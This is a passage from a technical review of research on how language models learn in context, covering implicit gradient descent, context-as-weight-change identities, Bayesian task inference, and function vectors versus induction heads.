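Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, made a stronger claim, that in-context learning in pretrained GPT models is a form of implicit fine-tuning. (Fine-tuning is further training of a model's weights on a particular task.) Their argument starts with a linear layer trained by gradient descent. Training adds to its weights a sum of terms, each made from a past input xᵢ and an error signal eᵢ. For a new input x, these terms contribute

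Σ eᵢ (xᵢ · x)

which has the form of linear attention. Dai and colleagues then ran the argument in reverse. If attention to the demonstrations has this form, it has the same effect as a change to the weights, with the value vectors in place of the error signals. But the algebra works for any value vectors, whether or not they measure an error. It also requires linear attention, so Dai and colleagues dropped the softmax for this part of the analysis.

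The experiments used two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, on six classification datasets. For each dataset, they put up to 32 demonstrations in the prompt. They also fine-tuned each model on the same demonstrations, in the same order, for one pass, changing only the weights that produce keys and values. Among the queries each model got wrong without demonstrations but right after fine-tuning, the smaller model got 86% right, and the larger model 89%, when given demonstrations in the prompt instead of fine-tuning.

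This overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because prompting was far more accurate than fine-tuning on most of the datasets. On the sentiment dataset SST2, the smaller model scored 70.5% without demonstrations, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with demonstrations in the prompt. Prompting must therefore have corrected at least 75% of the queries that the model originally got wrong. It would probably correct most of the queries that fine-tuning corrected, even if the two methods had nothing else in common.

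Dai and colleagues also measured how prompting and fine-tuning each changed the output of every attention layer. They then calculated the cosine similarity of the two changes, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity averaged 0.19 and 0.23 for the two models, compared with almost exactly 0 for random changes.

### Weak similarity measures

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, found a flaw in this measure. Dai and colleagues had rescaled every output vector to the same length before subtracting the original output. This left part of the original output in both changes, which made them look alike. Deutch and colleagues showed that two large, unrelated random changes can score 0.25, higher than either reported average. When they removed the rescaling, the average for the smaller model fell from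 0.19 to 0.10.

They then repeated the test on an untrained model, which can't learn in context. On four of five datasets, its layer outputs scored at least as high as the trained model's. A second measure, based on changes in attention, gave a less clear result. The trained model scored much higher on two datasets and about the same as the untrained one on the others. Still, a similarity score that an untrained model can match is poor evidence that training has produced an implicit learning algorithm.

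Deutch and colleagues also identified a difference in how information flows. During in-context learning, a layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. Ordinary fine-tuning calculates the loss at the end of the model and sends the gradient backwards, so the change to an early layer depends on all the later ones. The researchers tried a version of gradient descent in which each layer predicts the next token and learns only from its own prediction. This version resembled in-context learning more closely, raising the average similarity of layer outputs from 0.10 to 0.17, but the scores were still low.

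Researchers use "gradient descent" for two different things. Von Oswald and colleagues apply the term to a small rule that the layers represent as they process the prompt, while Dai and colleagues apply it to the language model's own weights. The evidence against the second idea doesn't refute the first, and success with small regression models doesn't support the second.

### Order, weights and training

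Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, objected to both ideas. The small models had trained only on prompts of regression examples, whereas a language model trains on ordinary text and acquires in-context learning as a by-product. Although some set of weights can perform gradient descent, ordinary training may not find it.

Shen and colleagues also found the hand-built weights unrealistic. At the scale of LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would have to be zero, and the real matrices are nowhere near that sparse. Counting zeros is a weak test, though, because a model could store inputs and outputs in mixed directions instead of separate entries, which would fill in the zeros without changing the computation. A more serious difficulty is that the hand-built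 weights depend on the number of demonstrations. Shen and colleagues note that nothing explains how a model with fixed weights would adjust to prompts of different lengths.

Shen and colleagues make a more direct argument from the order of the demonstrations. Order affects real language models, but a standard gradient step can't explain this because it adds up the errors on all the demonstrations. Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent also becomes sensitive to order if it processes the demonstrations one at a time, as Dai and colleagues did in their fine-tuning. That answers the argument in principle, but the size of the effect still counts against the equivalence. When Shen and colleagues tested LLaMA-7B on ten orderings of eight demonstrations, in-context learning was considerably more sensitive to order than two versions of gradient descent that process demonstrations sequentially.

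They also compared prompting and fine-tuning on the same demonstrations, using the ten most probable next tokens. Two prompts with the demonstrations in different orders shared more of these tokens than a prompt and a fine-tuned model did. Because the small rule might occupy only part of the model, they tried fine-tuning just the value weights of one middle or one deep layer, and again found a clear gap. They could not test every possible part, so the rule could still be elsewhere in the model.

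More recent models show the same gap. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025), in *IA2*, compared activations in Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models after prompting and after fine-tuning on the same demonstrations. The activations differed most in the middle layers. Training a model to reproduce the activations caused by prompting, before fine-tuning it as usual, improved its accuracy. With four examples from SST2, Qwen3-4B scored 65.2% after ordinary fine-tuning and 90.4% with the extra stage. Fine-tuning on the demonstrations alone evidently did not reproduce all of the prompt's effects.

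Both comparisons used models trained to convergence, so they do not directly test whether a prompt acts like one or two gradient steps. Still, they give little support to the idea that a prompt acts like fine-tuning the whole model. The more modest idea, that some layers fit a simple rule by successive corrections, is strongly supported in small regression models but has not been shown as convincingly in a language model trained on ordinary text.

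### Context as a change to the next layer's weights

A separate line of work starts from an exact identity. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, consider one transformer block, which consists of an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron. Let a be the attention layer's output for the current token without the context, and a_C its output with the context. The perceptron begins by multiplying this vector by a weight matrix W, so the context changes the result from Wa to Wa_C. The same result is available without the context if the matrix changes to W + ΔW, where

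ΔW = W(a_C − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Here aᵀ is a written as a row, and ‖a‖² is the dot product of a with itself. Since aᵀa = ‖a‖², multiplying ΔW by a gives W(a_C − a), which is exactly the difference the context made. The formula works whenever a is not zero, and it gives the smallest change to W that has this effect. The change has rank one, meaning it is a single column multiplied by a single row.

For example, suppose W leaves every vector unchanged, and the context changes the attention output for one token from a = (1, 0) to a_C = (1, 2). Then ΔW adds twice the first entry of a vector to its second entry, which turns (1, 0) into (1, 2). If the same context changes the output for another token from (0, 1) to (3, 1), that token needs a different change to the weights, because this ΔW leaves (0, 1) as it is.

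Real blocks also add the attention output directly to the running total, bypassing the perceptron. Dherin and colleagues account for this by adding the vector a_C − a to the block's final bias, the fixed vector that the perceptron adds to its output. Applying the two changes block by block reproduces the output of the whole stack. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the identity to every token position and to a more accurate version of the standard block with layer normalisation.

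Many current models lack the final bias, so *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2026) works out where else the second change could go. The result covers the Gemma, Llama, Falcon and Mistral designs, as well as mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their perceptrons. The general condition is that weight changes can compensate for any change in the perceptron's input and shift its output by any amount.

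Goldwaser and colleagues tested the result by asking Gemma 3 to write a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars as a slightly annoyed robot. They then removed the prompt, changed the weights according to their formulas, and recalculated the changes for every new token. In 32-bit arithmetic, the altered model produced the same text as the original model with the prompt. In a less precise number format, 87.5% of the tokens matched, and a more stable version of the formulas raised this to 100%.

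### Why the identity does not show optimisation

The identity holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained model. Because it is so general, it is useful for calculation but is weak evidence about what a model has learned. A rank-one matrix can turn any non-zero vector into any other, so a suitable weight change exists whether the attention layer has copied an answer, inferred a rule or produced nonsense. The identity therefore can't be used to tell whether a model is doing similarity retrieval or task inference.

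Dherin and colleagues also show that, as the context grows one token at a time, the successive changes to W can be written as steps of gradient descent. They acknowledge that this is a matter of algebra, since any sequence of changes can be written this way. For example, if a single weight goes from 2 to 5 and then to 4, and the learning rate is 1, the first change is a gradient step on the loss −3w and the second is a gradient step on the loss w. Anyone can choose such losses after seeing the changes. To show that a model optimises something, researchers would need a fixed loss that predicts the changes in advance.

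Such a loss exists in special cases. Dherin and colleagues prove that, with linear attention and suitably chosen weights, their implicit weight changes amount to one gradient descent step on the squared error, as in the construction of von Oswald and colleagues. They also found that, in a transformer trained on regression tasks, the implicit changes pointed in much the same direction as those from actual fine-tuning and reduced the error similarly. This evidence comes from a model trained specifically for regression. Goldwaser and colleagues caution that their own mathematical identity does not imply that a transformer runs a learning algorithm when it processes a prompt.

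Von Oswald and colleagues call their trained models "mesa-optimizers", meaning learned models that themselves carry out optimisation. These models reduce the squared error of a small rule on the examples in the prompt. Even if a model did run gradient descent on its demonstrations, that would not by itself give it a goal in the everyday sense, because the calculation involves no preference about the world and no plan to bring anything about.

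An implicit weight update also disappears with the context. ΔW describes the context's effect while the model processes it, but the computer never changes W itself. Without the context, a_C equals a and the formula gives ΔW = 0, so the next conversation starts with the original weights. Saving one ΔW would not preserve the prompt's effect, because each token needs its own. In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) combine the changes from many tokens into one fixed approximation, but someone has to calculate it and write it into the model.

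## Task inference as Bayesian updating

The most developed theory of task inference treats the prompt as evidence and each possible task as a hypothesis. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of every task. Multiply the task's probability before the evidence (the prior) by the probability that the task would have produced that evidence (the likelihood), and rescale the results so that they sum to one. The new probabilities are the posterior. With two hypotheses, the rule is easiest to use as odds:

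posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to choose between two urns, one with 30% red balls and one with 70%. They then draw balls from the chosen urn, putting each one back. Drawing a red ball is 0.7 / 0.3 ≈ 2.33 times as likely from the 70% urn as from the other, so each red multiplies the odds of the 70% urn by 2.33, and each ball of another colour divides them by 2.33. Nine reds in ten draws give odds of about 879 to 1 in favour of the 70% urn. Each red adds about 0.85 to the natural log of the odds and each other ball subtracts the same amount, for a total of 6.8 after the ten draws.

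To predict the next ball, a Bayesian predictor averages over both urns, weighting each by its posterior probability. After a single red ball, the prediction for red is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. After nine reds in ten, it is about 0.70, because almost all the weight is on one urn.

### Hidden concepts in pre-training text

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, applied this reasoning to language models. In their account, every training document has a hidden concept that determines which tokens tend to follow which. A Wikipedia biography, for example, usually goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict such documents well, a model has to work out the concept from the opening sentences. The same skill helps with a prompt that gives the nationalities of Albert Einstein and Mahatma Gandhi and then begins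 a sentence about Marie Curie. The biography concept fits best, and it leads to "Polish". The full prediction is an average:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

The sum covers all concepts and becomes an integral if they vary continuously.

Few-shot prompts, however, do not look like training documents. No biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and each such jump is misleading evidence about the concept. Xie and colleagues proved that, with enough demonstrations, the ideal predictor still gives the best possible answer if each demonstration provides more information about the concept than the jumps obscure. Ignoring the prior, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one is exp(n × r), where n is the number of demonstrations and r is the average log likelihood ratio per demonstration. If r settles at −0.5, ten demonstrations reduce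 the relative weight to about 0.007 and twenty reduce it to about 0.00005. Longer demonstrations help because every token, including those in the inputs, is evidence about the concept. Even if two concepts are too similar to distinguish, the bound on the extra error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the length of a demonstration.

The proof needs several assumptions:

- Each concept is a hidden Markov model, and the training text includes the concept behind the prompt.
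- The separator between demonstrations is not much more typical of one concept than of another.
- Demonstrations start in much the same way as training text does after a separator.
- The right concept gives every token and every transition some minimum probability.
- The model has learned the training distribution exactly.

Because of the last assumption, the theorem describes an ideal predictor of such text. It does not show whether a transformer comes close to that ideal, or what computation it would use to do so.

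Xie and colleagues generated 1,000 documents from five concepts and trained small models on them. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations. It stayed flat when the training text had only one concept, and in-context learning also failed when the text contained every possible transition at random. The models therefore needed documents with a consistent hidden structure, not just variety. LSTMs, an older type of network with no attention heads, did better than transformers. In one version of the data, with 64 demonstrations, they reached 96% accuracy, compared with 85% for the largest transformer. In-context learning on text of this kind therefore doesn't require attention-based copying.

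Two other results were less favourable. Reordering the same four demonstrations changed a transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. The models also failed on concepts absent from training, so they could select a known task but not learn a new one.

### A prior over linear rules

A prior can also cover infinitely many tasks. In the running regression example, suppose that both coefficients of the rule come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that each output includes random noise with variance 0.25. The average rule under the posterior is then the one found by ridge regression:

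w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here X holds the demonstrated inputs as rows, y holds their outputs, I is the identity matrix, and λ is the noise variance divided by the prior variance. For the two demonstrations in the example, the prediction for the query (0, 1) is −1 / (1 + 3λ + λ²). This is about −0.55 when λ = 0.25 and about −0.97 when λ = 0.01. As the noise variance approaches zero, the prediction approaches −1, which is the prediction of the rule that fits both demonstrations exactly.

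The prior pulls the answer towards 0 because large coefficients are improbable in advance and two noisy demonstrations are weak evidence. Stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect. In the earlier table, the prediction after four steps was −0.5. The Bayesian calculation also measures uncertainty. With λ = 0.25, the standard deviation of the rule's value at the query falls from 1 before the demonstrations to about 0.56 after them.

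### Memorising and generalising predictors

A Bayesian predictor's answer depends on which tasks its prior includes. The urn predictor above is a memorising predictor because its prior includes only the two training urns. A generalising predictor's prior includes the whole family from which those urns came. If that prior treats every proportion of red as equally likely, the predicted probability that the next draw is red is (1 + reds) / (2 + draws).

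| Draws so far | Memorising predictor | Generalising predictor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 red in 1 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| 9 reds in 10 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 90 reds in 100 | 0.70 | 0.89 |

The memorising predictor is right if the balls come from one of the two training urns, in which case the long run of reds was luck. But if they come from a new urn with 90% red, the predictor's probability of red can never rise above 0.70.

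Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, looked for the same contrast in transformers. They trained each model on a fixed set of linear rules with eight coefficients, then tested it on those rules and on new ones. With up to about 64 training rules, the models behaved like the memorising predictor and did badly on new rules. With more training rules, they moved towards ridge regression, the generalising predictor for this problem, despite a higher loss on the training rules.

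The threshold for this change was between 16,384 and 32,768 rules. Below it, further training on the same rules made a model more like the memorising predictor, and above it, more like the generalising one. The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of coefficients doubled, although the space of possible rules grows far faster. Raventós and colleagues called the behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian, because the best Bayesian predictor for the training data is the memorising one. But the generalising predictor, ridge regression, is also Bayesian, with a prior that covers every rule. The finding was about which prior the models had acquired, and it showed that they could do more than select a task from a stored list.

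### Why generalisation appears and later fades

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compared both predictors with transformers in three settings. One used urns with several types of ball, another used linear regression, and the third required the model to label a noisy copy of an item from earlier in the prompt. A predictor with no stored items can do this last task only by matching the query to the items in the prompt and using their labels, so here the generalising predictor does similarity retrieval.

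They placed each model between the two predictors with a relative distance:

relative distance = ½ × (1 + (d(h, G) − d(h, M)) / d(G, M))

Here d measures the difference between two sets of predictions, h is the transformer, G the generalising predictor and M the memorising one. The relative distance is 0 if h predicts exactly as G does and 1 if it predicts exactly as M does. In the urn example, if d is the absolute difference between predictions, a model that gives red a probability of 0.80 is 0.03 from G and 0.10 from M. G and M are 0.13 apart, so the model's relative distance is about 0.23.

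More training tasks moved the models towards the generalising predictor in all three settings. With an intermediate number of tasks, the models first came close to the generalising predictor and then, with more training, drifted towards the memorising one. This is transient generalisation. Wurgaft and colleagues explain it by a trade-off between loss and complexity. The memorising predictor has the lower loss on the training tasks, but it is more complex because it has to store them all. They treat training itself as Bayesian updating between the two predictors, with log odds in favour of memorising of

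η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔC

N is the amount of training, ΔL is the memorising predictor's advantage in loss, and ΔC is the penalty for its extra complexity. The complexity estimate comes from compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. The model's output is a mixture in which the memorising predictor has weight 1 / (1 + e^(−η)).

Suppose, for illustration, that α = 0.5, γΔL = 0.1 and ΔC = 20. After 10,000 training steps η is −10, and the model generalises almost perfectly. At 40,000 steps η is 0 and the two predictors have equal weight, and by 90,000 steps η is 10 and the model memorises. A larger set of training tasks takes more space to store and covers the family better, which reduces the advantage of memorising the set. If ΔC doubles and ΔL halves, the crossover moves from 40,000 steps to 640,000. If an experiment stopped before then, the model would generalise and appear to have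 passed a threshold.

With only three fitted constants, the formula's weights correlated at 0.98 or more with the measured relative distances in each setting. In the urn setting, Wurgaft and colleagues also found that models drifted slowly towards memorising even with many tasks, whereas Raventós and colleagues had reported that models above the threshold only move closer to the generalising predictor. It is unclear how far either result applies to natural language, because nobody has a list of the tasks in web text and a real model may have many more than two predictors.

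### How closely small models match the ideal

When training covers many tasks, the Bayesian prediction has the lowest expected loss. A well-trained model should therefore look Bayesian on its training distribution, whatever its mechanism. In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, Wakayama and Suzuki (2026) use this fact to split a model's squared error into two parts. The "Bayes gap" measures how far the model is from the ideal Bayesian predictor, and the posterior variance is the uncertainty that remains even for that predictor. When training mixes several types of task, such as straight lines and curves, the ideal predictor's uncertainty about the type shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate, and the uncertainty that remains comes from the difficulty of the particular task.

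Their bound on the Bayes gap applies to a transformer that attends equally to every demonstration. It encodes each demonstration, averages the codes, and passes the average and the query to another network. Approximating Bayesian prediction therefore does not require weighting demonstrations by their similarity to the query. But this design makes the order of the demonstrations irrelevant, so the proof does not cover ordinary language models.

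A transformer that makes the same mistakes as a Bayesian predictor gives stronger evidence of Bayesian updating than one that only matches its correct predictions. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained transformers on sequences in which each token stood for a pair of symbols that changed independently. They then scrambled the token labels, which broke the independence. A Bayesian predictor that still assumes independence keeps making errors however long the sequence gets. In one condition, they calculated that its permanent extra loss would be 2.237 bits per token. After 1,024 tokens, the Bayesian predictor's extra loss was 2.299 bits and the transformer's was 2.309.

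Transformers needed more capacity to match the ideal predictor when the structure was hidden. When the assignment of pairs to tokens changed with every sequence, two-layer transformers did slightly worse than a Bayesian predictor that ignored the pairs. Eight-layer models with more training had an extra loss of about 0.040 bits, close to the ideal predictor's 0.038.

Different beliefs can produce identical predictions. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) give an example in which two priors lead to the same average prediction, although one posterior has a single peak and the other has two. To recover a model's beliefs, they sample many long continuations of a prompt and estimate the task from each one. For a model trained on coin flips, the proportion of ones varied across continuations much as the correct posterior implies. The diversity threshold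 and transient generalisation both reappeared with this method, so they are not artefacts of comparing predictions.

### Tests of coherence in language models

All of these models were trained only on the tasks in question. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests whether general language models, including Llama 2, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, satisfy the martingale property. This property requires that a predictor's forecast stay the same, on average, when its own guesses are added to its input.

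The generalising urn predictor meets this condition. After nine reds in ten draws, it gives red a probability of 10/12. Suppose we sample the next draw from this forecast instead of from the urn. With probability 10/12 the simulated ball is red and the forecast rises to 11/13, and with probability 2/12 it is another colour and the forecast falls to 10/13. The average is (10/12 × 11/13) + (2/12 × 10/13) = 10/12, the same as the original forecast. Falck and colleagues use a clinical trial to show why this matters in practice. If a company has results for 50 of 100 patients and a model fills in the rest, the simulated results should not shift the forecast on average, because they add no information.

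In the experiments, the models saw 50 coin flips and then generated more. Most models passed over 25 generated flips, with GPT-4 the main exception, but failures were more frequent over 100. Long continuations are a harsh test because a small chance of going wrong at each step adds up. A 1% chance per flip becomes 22% over 25 flips and 63% over 100. But all the models except GPT-3.5 clearly failed a shorter test with normally distributed numbers. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

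Their test assumes that the predictor's prior treats the order of the data as irrelevant, as it is for coin flips. A predictor whose prior favours sequences that change partway through, as ordinary text often does, can fail the test while following Bayes' rule. The results therefore rule out a Bayesian predictor that has inferred that the data are independent draws from one source, but not every possible prior. However, a theory that allows any prior predicts very little.

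In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a more ordinary task, asking Llama-3.1-8B to answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly with its earlier answers in view. The average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list with five answers the model had given independently removed most of the drift, and fine-tuning also reduced it. A steady average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property, so the model may still be incoherent in other ways.

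### What order effects cost

An exact Bayesian predictor that treats the demonstrations as independent would give the same answer in any order, but language models' answers change with the order. *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) accepts that this refutes an exact posterior, but argues that the size of the error matters more. It shows that the average extra loss from using a single order has two parts: the loss that would remain after averaging the predictions over all orders, and the loss that averaging would remove.

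For sequences of random binary symbols, both parts were small. After 256 symbols, the predictions of Qwen2.5-7B (with a 1% share of uniform guessing mixed in) had a log loss 0.020 bits per symbol higher than the Bayesian predictions. A model that simply predicted the running frequency could also produce this small gap, because the two methods give nearly the same predictions after so many symbols. After only four symbols, the model's order-averaged prediction was 0.134 bits closer to the Bayesian prediction than to the running frequency, which gives zero probability to any symbol that has not yet appeared.

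Order effects seem to come from how transformers encode position. Chlon and colleagues trained small transformers with no position information and found that order had no measurable effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, restarting the position count at each demonstration cut the variation between orders to about a twentieth and raised the loss only slightly. The same change increased the loss fivefold in a task where the first demonstration had a special meaning, so sensitivity to order is useful when a demonstration's position matters, even though it is a nuisance when the examples are interchangeable.

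The effect of order also varies between tasks. On a set of exam questions, averaging over 16 orders left accuracy at about 70%. On questions to be answered from supplied passages, averaging lowered the loss by 0.104 nats per token for Qwen2.5-7B but by only 0.010 for Llama-3.1-8B. Xie and colleagues found much larger swings in their small models, which is another reason not to treat order effects as negligible in general.

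Other studies examined the size of the updates. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that models broadly follow Bayesian updating on biased coins and that most errors come from a poor prior. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, showed seven models 100 coin flips, one per conversation turn, and reached a less favourable conclusion. The models' estimates usually moved in the right direction, but smaller models often moved too little and larger ones frequently overshot towards 0 or 1. A poor prior is unlikely to explain persistent overshooting, because the influence of most priors fades as evidence accumulates.

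### Acting like a Bayesian and computing a posterior

A model can give Bayesian answers without an explicit posterior. The induction circuits that D'Angelo and colleagues analysed do this by counting. A model may also represent the right beliefs but fail to use them. In a film-rating task, Samanta and colleagues found that larger models were better at identifying a user's type from past ratings, but this did not reliably improve their predictions of the user's rating for a held-out film.

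Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) turn this distinction into four requirements in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. A model should act as a Bayesian would, represent the right beliefs, act on those beliefs, and use the right calculation to convert them into choices. They tested an assistant that recommends flights over five rounds and learns the user's preferences from their choices. They compared two versions of Gemma 2 9B, one trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant and the other on the flights that users actually preferred.

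The first version agreed with the ideal assistant 84% of the time and the second 69%, compared with about 33% for guessing. When the first version was wrong, it tended to favour the ideal assistant's second choice, as a Bayesian with slightly inaccurate beliefs would. Tsvilodub and colleagues could estimate both versions' beliefs about the user from their internal activations. But more accurate beliefs were not associated with better choice probabilities, and altering the beliefs changed the recommendations only partly. Transferring beliefs from the first version to the second improved the second's recommendations, but not to the first's level. The two versions therefore differed both in their beliefs and in how they turned those beliefs into choices.

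## How an inferred task is represented inside the model

If a model works out the task before it answers, its activations should contain a representation of the task that is separate from the particular examples. In 2023, two groups found vectors that fit this description. Hendel, Geva and Globerson proposed that a model compresses the demonstrations into a single task vector, which then determines how it processes the query (*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*). Todd, Li and colleagues built a similar vector from the outputs of a few attention heads and called it a function vector (*Function Vectors in Large Language Models*).

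### Extracting and testing a task vector

In their first test, Todd and colleagues gave GPT-J few-shot prompts that demonstrated antonyms, recorded the activation vector at the last token of each prompt, and averaged these vectors. When they then gave the model a new word with no demonstrations and added the average to the running total at layer 12, it produced the antonym 24.3% of the time. Since the prompts contained different words, the average mostly kept what the prompts had in common, which was the task.

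A more selective method worked better. For each attention head, they took these steps:

1. Average the head's output at the last token over many prompts for one task.
2. Take another prompt for the task and give each demonstration a random output, so that there is no longer a consistent rule.
3. Run the model on this scrambled prompt, but replace the head's output with the average from the first step.
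4. Measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

The head's function-vector score is this rise:

Score = P(correct answer | scrambled prompt, head's output replaced) − P(correct answer | scrambled prompt)

For instance, if the replacement raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.25, the score is 0.15. Todd and colleagues averaged the scores over prompts and tasks and picked the ten highest-scoring of GPT-J's 448 heads. A task's function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs for that task. The researchers inserted this vector about a third of the way through the model's layers and measured accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and translation into French.

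| Model | Scrambled demonstrations | Same, with function vector | No demonstrations | Same, with function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures cover only queries that the model answered correctly with ten intact demonstrations, so they show how much of an existing ability the vector restores. The vector also worked in ordinary prose. When GPT-J completed a sentence about what a word usually means, it gave the antonym 67.7% of the time with the antonym vector and 0.3% without it.

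The function vector seems to start a computation rather than contain the answer. It has a strong effect in early and middle layers but a much weaker one in late layers, which suggests that later layers have to act on it. It often favours words of the right kind, such as city names, but Todd and colleagues could not reconstruct a working vector from that information alone.

The method has limits. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that effective vectors tend to come only from certain tokens, such as the colon just before an answer. In the same experiments, function vectors failed to restore tasks without demonstrations in Gemma 3 models.

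### Which heads few-shot accuracy depends on

Yin and Steinhardt compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They calculated function-vector scores on 26 tasks and measured ten-shot accuracy on 19 others. To disable a head, they replaced its output with its average output across tasks, which removes any information about the current task.

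The two groups of heads are mostly separate. In seven of the models, the top 2% by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no heads in common, and in the others the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the scores are correlated. In most models, the function-vector heads had higher induction scores than at least 90% of all heads. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores therefore also removes some that encode the task.

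To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt spared the top 2% of function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than 1 billion weights, removing the remaining induction heads reduced accuracy only slightly more than removing random heads, while removing the remaining function-vector heads still reduced it substantially. The gap grew with model size, and in the smallest model the two groups had similar effects.

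This suggests another explanation for the results of Crosbie and Shutova. They found large losses after removing induction heads, but they did not exclude function-vector heads from the removal, which may have contributed to the losses. They also found that blocking attention to matching examples reduced accuracy. That result is hard to attribute to either type of head, because function-vector heads also attend mainly to the demonstrated outputs.

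The comparison favours function-vector heads in one respect, because their score measures an effect on few-shot answers, whereas the induction score measures only where a head attends in random text. Heads that improve answers on 26 tasks are likely to matter on 19 similar tasks.

The token-loss difference, by contrast, depended more on induction heads in models with more than 345 million weights, although the gap narrowed with size.

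*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, from October 2026, adds measurements of how the importance of function-vector and induction heads changes with position in the text. It covers a standard model with 3 billion weights, a "grown" model that began with four layers and gained more by duplication during training, and a "looped" model that runs one block of layers twice. All three showed the same contrast between few-shot accuracy and the token-loss difference. When the researchers removed 9% of the heads, the harm from losing function-vector heads levelled off after the first few tokens, while the harm from losing induction heads kept growing along the 4,096-token context. Losing induction heads eventually did more harm in the grown and looped models, but function-vector heads remained more important throughout in the standard model. Induction heads may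 become more useful because a longer text contains more earlier passages to copy from.

### Whether task encoding develops from copying

Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training that fell as their function-vector scores rose, and no head changed in the other direction.

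Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism, although some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. The heads that change may instead do both jobs, so their attention no longer looks like pure induction. But this fits poorly with the ablations, in which removing function-vector heads with low induction scores greatly hurt performance.

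Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested whether copying has to come first by leaving a token out of the training loss whenever an induction head could have predicted it by copying. The model therefore gained nothing from correctly predicting these tokens, 31.7% of the total. The resulting 1-billion-weight model had fewer and weaker induction heads than a normally trained model, and its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower.

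The altered model still developed function-vector heads, and it learned to do few-shot tasks at about the same point in training as the normal model. On 34 tasks that require more than copying, such as naming capitals, the altered model scored 19.5% and the normal model 20.6%. When the demonstrations never included the query's answer, the altered model scored 22.1% and the normal model 15.1%, so some of the normal model's success had evidently come from copying answers that appeared in the prompt. Strong induction heads therefore aren't necessary for task encoding, at least at this model size. Weak ones may still be necessary, since the altered training did not eliminate them.

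### Heads that work against the correct answer

Removing a whole group of heads can also hide differences within it. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) gave three Pythia models prompts with four labelled pairs of numbers. The labels followed an unstated rule, such as A if the two numbers add up to more than 7 and B otherwise. Among the heads that responded to the task, some supported the correct label and others suppressed it. Removing the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points.

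In the smallest model, on one family of rules, removing the supporting heads lowered the log odds of the correct label by 0.25, removing the suppressing heads raised them by 0.29, and removing both had almost no net effect. The intact model was right only 54.6% of the time, barely better than guessing, so suppression may be less important in models that can do the task. Still, when removing a group of heads changes little, the group may contain heads whose effects cancel out. This possibility also applies to the pure induction heads in the study by Yin and Steinhardt.

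### How demonstrations combine

A model has to build its task vector from separate demonstrations. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, studied this mainly in Gemma 2 2B. For each demonstration, they restricted attention so that the last token could use only that demonstration and the query, then extracted a function vector. A weighted sum of these vectors closely matched the function vector from the full prompt, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925. Inserting the sum into prompts without demonstrations restored most of the same behaviour. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) likewise conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the demonstrations.

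The model therefore combines its examples in a weighted sum, much as in similarity retrieval, but it sums vectors that encode the task, not the examples' outputs. This avoids the main limit of averaging outputs, because several vectors that each encode translation into French can add up to one that leads the model to produce a French word that isn't in the prompt.

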